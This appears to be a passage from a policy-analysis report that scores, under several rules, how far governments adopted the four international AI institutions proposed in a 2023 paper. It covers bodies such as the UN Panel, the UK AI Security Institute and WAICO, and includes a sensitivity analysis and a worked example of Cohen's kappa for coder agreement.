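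The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, so the paper could have influenced that decision. But the main elements were in place by June, when the government had already turned towards safety research and companies had promised it access to their models. Nabil also records, citing a press report from that month, that Sunak was promoting an international body like CERN. The most distinctive idea the British government could have taken from the paper's AI Safety Project was shared international control, but the government created a national institute instead.

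### Which credits stand

| Claim | Verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The paper entered the UN's debate about AI institutions | Supported | UN University researchers discussed it in September 2023 |
| The IPCC was a model for the UN Panel | Supported | The UN's advisers named it as a precedent |
| The paper helped to bring about the UN Panel | Possible | The advisers could have known it, but their case for a panel does not cite it or copy a distinctive feature |
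| The paper helped to bring about the Safety Report | Possible | Bengio advised the British taskforce beforehand, but Sunak credited the IPCC |
| The paper influenced the change from taskforce to AI Safety Institute | Possible, but weak | The change came later, but the government had turned towards safety by June |
| The paper led to GPAI, the UN advisory body or the British taskforce | Fails on dates | All three plans were public before July 2023 |

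None of the proposals for the four institutions has therefore been confirmed to have influenced governments. This does not lower any adoption score, but it means the UN Panel is much better evidence that governments wanted a scientific panel than that Ho and colleagues influenced them.

The judgement "possible" also depends on the surviving evidence, so it could change. The advisory body's working papers might show which proposals its members read, and Nabil's letter would show whether Gill received an account of the four models. The diplomats from Costa Rica and Spain who led the negotiations could say which texts they consulted. People tend to remember more influence after a project succeeds, so a dated draft that cites the 2023 paper in its notes would be stronger evidence than an interview.

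## The four institutions scored under different rules

If governments had fully adopted all four institutions proposed in 2023, the score would be four points. In early December 2026 it was 0 under the same-name rule and 3 under the rule that counts work at any level of government. The UN Panel and Britain's AI Security Institute account for two of those three points.

### Published assessments

Some published work measures something close, but no published assessment appears to score all four institutions against the 2023 paper. The literature is scattered, so one may exist. The scores below are therefore original, and each comes with a reason that others can dispute.

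Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) compare 15 AI governance bodies and agreements in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*. One of their scales measures formal structure from 0 to 5, with one point each for a secretariat, a budget, a published charter, voting rules and a settled membership. The EU's AI Act gets 5, the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) gets 4, and the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue, which were scored together, get 3. WAICO got 1, a month before its founders signed an agreement that would probably raise its score.

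GPAI scores higher than the UN Panel if adoption is measured by how many of the usual parts of an organisation each has. But GPAI never regularly assessed the whole field of AI, which is the Panel's main job, and this is a reason not to measure adoption that way.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) uses 22 indicators to assess how well 24 countries had prepared for frontier AI risks by the end of August 2026. Most had made good progress in setting up responsible institutions but were weaker at testing systems, verifying compliance and holding developers to account. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. These are national scores, so a country could do well even if no international institution existed, but verification is also weak internationally.

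*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) examines where proposals made since 2023 agree and whether they are feasible. A proposal could agree with the others and be feasible without any government acting on it.

### Twenty scores

In this table, 0 means no adoption, 0.5 partial adoption and 1 full adoption.

| Rule | Commission on Frontier AI | Advanced AI Governance Organization | Frontier AI Collaborative | AI Safety Project | Total |
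|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same name | 0: no body has the title | 0: no body has the title | 0: no body has the title | 0: there are AI safety institutes, but no AI Safety Project | 0 |
| New international body with the core mandate | 1: the UN Panel has the mandate and has begun reporting | 0: no new body has the job of setting standards for advanced AI | 0.5: WAICO's aims include access, but it has not started work | 0.5: the Network's purpose covers evaluation only | 2 |
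| Function performed internationally by anyone | 1: the UN Panel and the Safety Report assess opportunities and risks | 0.5: voluntary codes exist, with little help for states | 0.5: some capacity-building, but no known supply of frontier systems | 0.5: joint tests and shared grants | 2.5 |
| Function performed at any level | 1: the same two bodies do the work | 0.5: the EU has binding rules, but most states get little help | 0.5: no state is known to fill the gap in supply | 1: the UK institute evaluates models and does safety research | 3 |
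| All essential features present | 0.5: the UN Panel has published only a preliminary report | 0: no single body sets standards for advanced AI and helps states to apply them | 0: WAICO has no clear mandate for handling dangerous technology | 0: no multinational body is known to have both the computing power and the model access | 0.5 |

The totals make the rules easier to compare, but they are not marks for the 2023 paper, because Ho and colleagues never gave the four institutions equal weight. The scores also don't measure uptake of the paper's proposals. WAICO earns half a point under the new-body rule, for example, although António Guterres called it a "natural development" of an initiative that Xi Jinping proposed in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

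Only the scores for the Governance Organization and the Safety Project differ across the three middle rows; those for the Commission and the Collaborative stay the same. The total rises from 2 to 2.5 because older bodies such as the G7 do some of the Governance Organization's work, though nobody has founded a new body for it. It then rises to 3 because a national institute does the Safety Project's research more fully than any international body does.

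The all-features rule gives a much lower total because a single body must have every feature. The UK's researchers and the Network's international membership no longer count together toward the same institution.

The Safety Project's 0 under that rule is the least certain score in the table. The Alignment Project, the research fund led by the UK institute, has partners in more than one country and offers cloud computing, but it is unclear whether its researchers can access companies' confidential models. The total counts this unknown as a 0, but even partial access would raise the score to 0.5.

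### The eight functions

Scoring the eight functions separately avoids the question of how to group them into institutions. The next table counts only international work that governments and other bodies have added since July 2023.

| Function | Added by December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct or support AI safety research | Joint tests by the Network; shared grants | 0.5 |
| Build consensus on opportunities and risks | The UN Panel and the Safety Report | 1 |
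| Develop frontier AI | Plans only | 0 |
| Distribute and enable access to cutting-edge AI | Capacity-building and open tools | 0.5 |
| Set safety norms and standards | The G7 code and shared advice on evaluation | 0.5 |
| Support implementation of standards | Evaluation methods shared among institutes | 0.5 |
| Monitor compliance | Companies' reports on themselves | 0.5 |
| Control AI inputs | No new international arrangement known | 0 |

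The total is 3.5 out of 8, or 44%. Under the matching rule for institutions, which also counts international work by anyone, it was 2.5 out of 4, or 63%. Both totals are based on the same facts. Developing frontier AI and controlling inputs each have their own row here, but they hardly affect the institutional scores because developing frontier AI is optional for the Collaborative and no institution is clearly responsible for controlling inputs.

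Excluding earlier work affects the score for input controls most. The summary table by Ho and colleagues lists existing efforts for consensus-building, standards and input controls. If each of these three functions had earned half a point, the paper would have scored 1.5 out of 8 on the day it appeared. Three governments had imposed export controls before July 2023, so counting earlier work would raise the December 2026 score for input controls to 0.5 and the total to 4.

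The baseline for implementation is also uncertain. Ho and colleagues found little support of this kind in 2023, but UNESCO was already offering governments tools for applying its 2021 recommendation on AI ethics. *Global AI governance* (Roberts, Hine and colleagues, 2024) reports that fewer than a quarter of the countries that adopted the recommendation had worked with UNESCO on those tools. More countries may have used them since then, but a scorer could credit only the increase.

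The half point for monitoring is the most debatable. The 2023 paper defines the function as conducting audits or evaluations and issuing certificates or licences. The OECD does none of these when it publishes companies' answers about how they follow the G7 code. But the paper's later discussion of monitoring includes self-reporting as the least intrusive method. A scorer who relied on the definition would give monitoring 0, which would reduce the total to 3.

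Counting work by single governments and the EU would raise the total to 5. Safety research would get a full point for the UK institute, and standards would get one for the EU's binding rules. Control of inputs would rise to 0.5 because the paper counts models as inputs, and the US government's June 2026 order to Anthropic restricted access to two models.

### Changing one judgement at a time

Some of the twenty scores depend on judgements that a careful reader could reject. Each row below changes only one judgement and gives the new totals out of four.

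| Judgement changed | Same name | New body | International function | Any level | All features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 0.5 |
| "Institute" is a small enough change from "Project" | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 0.5 |
| WAICO's role in harmonising standards counts towards the Governance Organization | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 0.5 |
| The UN Panel is not operating until it publishes a full report | 0 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
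| Capacity-building earns nothing unless someone also supplies frontier systems | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| The UK institute does only part of the Safety Project's research | 0 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| A Safety Project can belong to one country | 0 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 1 |
| The EU is an international body and does the Governance Organization's job for its members | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 1 |

None of these changes moves a total by more than half a point, and the rules that gave low totals before the changes still do. The highest total under the all-features rule is 1, while the lowest for a new international body is 1.5. The choice of rule therefore affects the result more than any one of these judgements.

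The most important disputes are over the status of the UN Panel and the EU, because each changes three totals. The Panel's first comprehensive report, due in 2027, should settle the first dispute. The second will remain, because it depends on whether a body that gives outside governments no vote can count as "international". Even if the EU does count, it would earn only half a point under the all-features rule, because its AI Act also covers many systems that are far from the frontier.

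Other disputes don't affect the totals. For example, it doesn't matter whether the UN Panel is fully intergovernmental, because the all-features rule uses the lowest score and the Panel already has a 0.5 for scientific rigour.

Several small changes in the same direction can still add up. A strict scorer might discount the UN Panel until 2027, ignore capacity-building and give the UK institute only half credit. The total for work at any level would then fall from 3 to 1.5.

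### Measuring agreement between coders

A second person who scored the same cells would probably disagree with some of the results. The simplest way to measure this is to count how often two coders give the same score, but they would sometimes agree even if they were guessing. In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a measure that allows for such luck, called kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

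p_o is the share of cells on which the coders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each score. Kappa is 1 when they agree on everything, 0 when they agree as often as chance would predict, and negative when they agree less often than that.

Suppose two coders, Ana and Ben, each score twenty cells. These results are invented.

| | Ben: 0 | Ben: 0.5 | Ben: 1 | Ana's total |
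|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: 0 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Ana: 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| Ana: 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Ben's total | 7 | 8 | 5 | 20 |

Ana and Ben agree on 6 + 5 + 3 = 14 of the 20 cells, so p_o is 14/20, or 0.70. Multiplying their totals for each score, adding the results and dividing by 20² gives p_e = (8 × 7 + 8 × 8 + 4 × 5)/400 = 140/400, or 0.35. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.35)/(1 − 0.35), or about 0.54, which means they achieved a little over half of the agreement that was possible beyond chance.

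Ordinary kappa counts every disagreement equally, although a 0 and a 0.5 are closer than a 0 and a 1. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for smaller disagreements. Ana and Ben's scores differ by half a point in all six of their disagreements, and if each counts as half an agreement, kappa rises to about 0.63.

Kappa can also be low when the rate of agreement is high. Suppose that under the same-name rule, each coder gave 0 to 19 of 20 cells and 0.5 to the other, but they disagreed about which name was close enough for the 0.5. They would agree on 18 cells, or 90%. But because both coders almost always enter 0, chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement, so kappa would be about −0.05.

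Twenty cells are too few to estimate kappa precisely. Ana and Ben's ordinary kappa is 0.54, with a rough 95% confidence interval of 0.23 to 0.85. A reliable figure would require more bodies or several scoring dates. Even a perfect kappa would not prove that the scores were right, since two coders can make the same mistake.

Clearer instructions would prevent many of the disagreements in the sensitivity table. Coders should have a one-sentence description of each institution's core task, with a note on whether words such as "cutting-edge" are essential. They also need a list of acceptable variations on each title, a decision on whether the EU counts as international, and a definition of "operating" that makes clear whether a preliminary report is enough.

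They also need to know how much to trust a founding text. Guey and colleagues warn that early declarations tend to be broad while mature law is specific, so a new organisation can look more complete on paper than an old one. This matters most under the new-body rule, because the function rules credit only work an organisation has done.

Both coders should use the same evidence and cut-off date. They could practise on a body outside the main set, such as GPAI, and revise any instruction they interpret differently. They should then score the real cells separately and calculate kappa before discussing their answers, because agreement reached in discussion is weak evidence that the instructions were clear.

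### The same bodies in seven categories

The result also depends on how the 2023 paper divides up the field. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023), published two months later, reviewed 49 proposals for new AI institutions and sorted them into seven models. It put the Commission, the Safety Project and the Collaborative under one model each, but the Governance Organization under two, because that body would coordinate rules and might also monitor compliance.

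The table below applies the rule that counts international work by anyone.

| Model | Matching 2023 proposal | Main bodies or efforts by December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus-building | Commission | UN Panel; Safety Report | 1 |
| Political consensus-building and norm-setting | None | UN Global Dialogue; G7 code; Paris Call | 1 |
| Coordination of policy and regulation | Governance Organization | Network's shared methods; OECD reporting on the G7 code | 0.5 |
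| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | Governance Organization | None that verifies compliance | 0 |
| Stabilisation and emergency response | None | US–China channel for AI incidents, announced but not known to have been used | 0 |
| International joint research | AI Safety Project | Network; Alignment Project | 0.5 |
| Distribution of benefits and access | Collaborative | UN capacity-building network; Current AI | 0.5 |

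The total is 3.5 out of 7, or 50%, compared with 63% for the original four institutions. The whole drop comes from splitting the Governance Organization into coordination and enforcement. Coordination keeps the half point for voluntary standards and enforcement gets zero, so the five models with a 2023 counterpart score 2.5 out of 5. The other two models score 1 out of 2, which leaves the percentage at 50%.

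The split gives monitoring much more weight. It was optional for the Governance Organization, but in the seven-model scheme enforcement has its own row and counts as much as scientific assessment.

Work that the 2023 paper left out can also count under the seven models. The Global Dialogue did not count towards any of the four institutions, but it fits the political model well because it is a regular meeting where governments discuss AI policy. A warning channel between the US and Chinese governments would count under emergency response once there was evidence that they had used it.

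The joint research model is also broader than the Safety Project because it includes plans to build AI systems. *Building CERN for AI*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes a European project that would cost an estimated €30–35 billion over its first three years. If European governments built it, joint research could score a full point, but the Safety Project's score would not rise unless the European project also studied safety.

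A different list of four institutions would score much worse. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers national regulation, an International AI Agency, a Secure Chips Agreement and an American-led partnership with allies to develop frontier AI. This list omits the UN Panel, the clearest success on the 2023 list. A scorer in December 2026 would find some national regulation and no known body doing the other three jobs.

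### What each rule can answer

People who reach different totals may be asking different questions.

| Rule | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Same name | Have governments used the paper's title? |
| New international body with the core mandate | Have governments founded an institution for this job? |
| Function performed internationally by anyone | Is anyone doing this job across borders? |
| Function performed at any level | Is any public body doing this job? |
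| All essential features present | Does one institution have everything the job requires? |

The same-name rule is useful mainly for tracing how a phrase spreads, and it misses many borrowed ideas. AEI's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* notes that both critics and supporters have called the UN Panel an "IPCC for AI". The IPCC was the Commission's main model, but the Panel would earn no credit for that label under this rule.

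Some critics ask whether an institution can examine AI models before release, which none of the five rules measures directly. Gabriel Accascina, a former UN Development Programme official, argued in July 2026 that the UN deals only with the demand side of AI, by studying the technology's effects, writing ethical principles and helping countries use systems that others have built. It has no technical staff who can examine a laboratory's work before a model is released. The Next Web's *UN’s first global AI science panel warns the window to govern the* (2026) reports that two countries hold about 90% of the computing power behind the leading systems, so most governments have no laboratories of their own to inspect.

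Accascina points out that the American and British institutes already test models through voluntary agreements, and asks why other countries should not have the same assurance. He proposes creating a small UN evaluation unit and inviting companies to extend those agreements to it. He argues that companies might accept because a trusted international test would help them sell in more countries. The Network narrows the gap a little by sharing testing methods among its members, but those methods are of limited use to a government without access to the models.

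If access to unreleased models were an essential feature of every institution, the Commission's score under the all-features rule would fall to 0, and so would the total. The 2023 paper proposed such access for the Safety Project but not for the Commission, so this would be an unfair test of its proposals. It is a reasonable test of whether international oversight of frontier AI exists, and Accascina is right that it does not.

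Other researchers think that scoring institutions one by one is a mistake. They describe AI governance as a regime complex, a term that Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced in 2004 for overlapping institutions that govern the same subject without a hierarchy. Climate policy is the usual example. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the climate regime complex includes treaties, the IPCC, development banks, the G20, networks of cities and groups of private companies. Whether a single World Climate Organization exists would be a poor measure of climate governance.

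The Carnegie Endowment gives several reasons to expect the same for AI. Different bodies can work on science, access and military uses at the same time. Membership can be universal for some tasks and small for others, and governments can make progress through voluntary agreements when a treaty isn't possible. The disadvantages are gaps, duplicated work and forum shopping, in which a government that dislikes one body's rules turns to another body or starts its own. Guey and colleagues see WAICO partly as forum shopping by dissatisfied states trying to compete with Western-led institutions.

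A regime complex still needs a test it could fail, or any collection of bodies would count as a success. Roberts and colleagues offered part of such a test in 2024, when they called the AI regime complex weak because most of its institutions worked separately. A strong one would have common goals, shared information, partnerships between institutions and ways to resolve conflicts. They preferred to strengthen existing bodies and doubted that governments could create several new ones through a strong democratic procedure.

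By that test the web had improved by December 2026 but was still weak. The OECD collects reports on a code that the G7 wrote, the UN Panel cites the Safety Report, and the signatories of the Paris Call have promised to use the Network's work on evaluation. But there is no procedure for settling disagreements between the UN Panel and the Safety Report, and nothing ties WAICO's future standards to those promised in Paris. Roberts and colleagues had thought a UN expert body desirable but doubtful, and the General Assembly created one, the UN Panel, without a vote. They had considered a set of new institutions unlikely, and one panel falls far short of that.

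The outcomes look more favourable if any useful work counts. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the UN as a leading force in AI governance, citing the Panel, the Dialogue and UNESCO's tools for governments, along with a Global Fund for AI and a capacity-building network that Guterres announced in July. The function rules come closest to this view, but they would exclude UNESCO's work from before July 2023 and give no credit for the fund until it had money to spend.

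Counting working functions makes practical sense. A health ministry that wants to know whether an AI system is safe needs a competent evaluation, and it may not care whether the evaluators work for the UN, the OECD or the British government, unless that government stops sharing the results. Counting work at any level therefore gives a good picture of what public bodies can do today, while the international rules are better for judging whether other countries have a share in the work.
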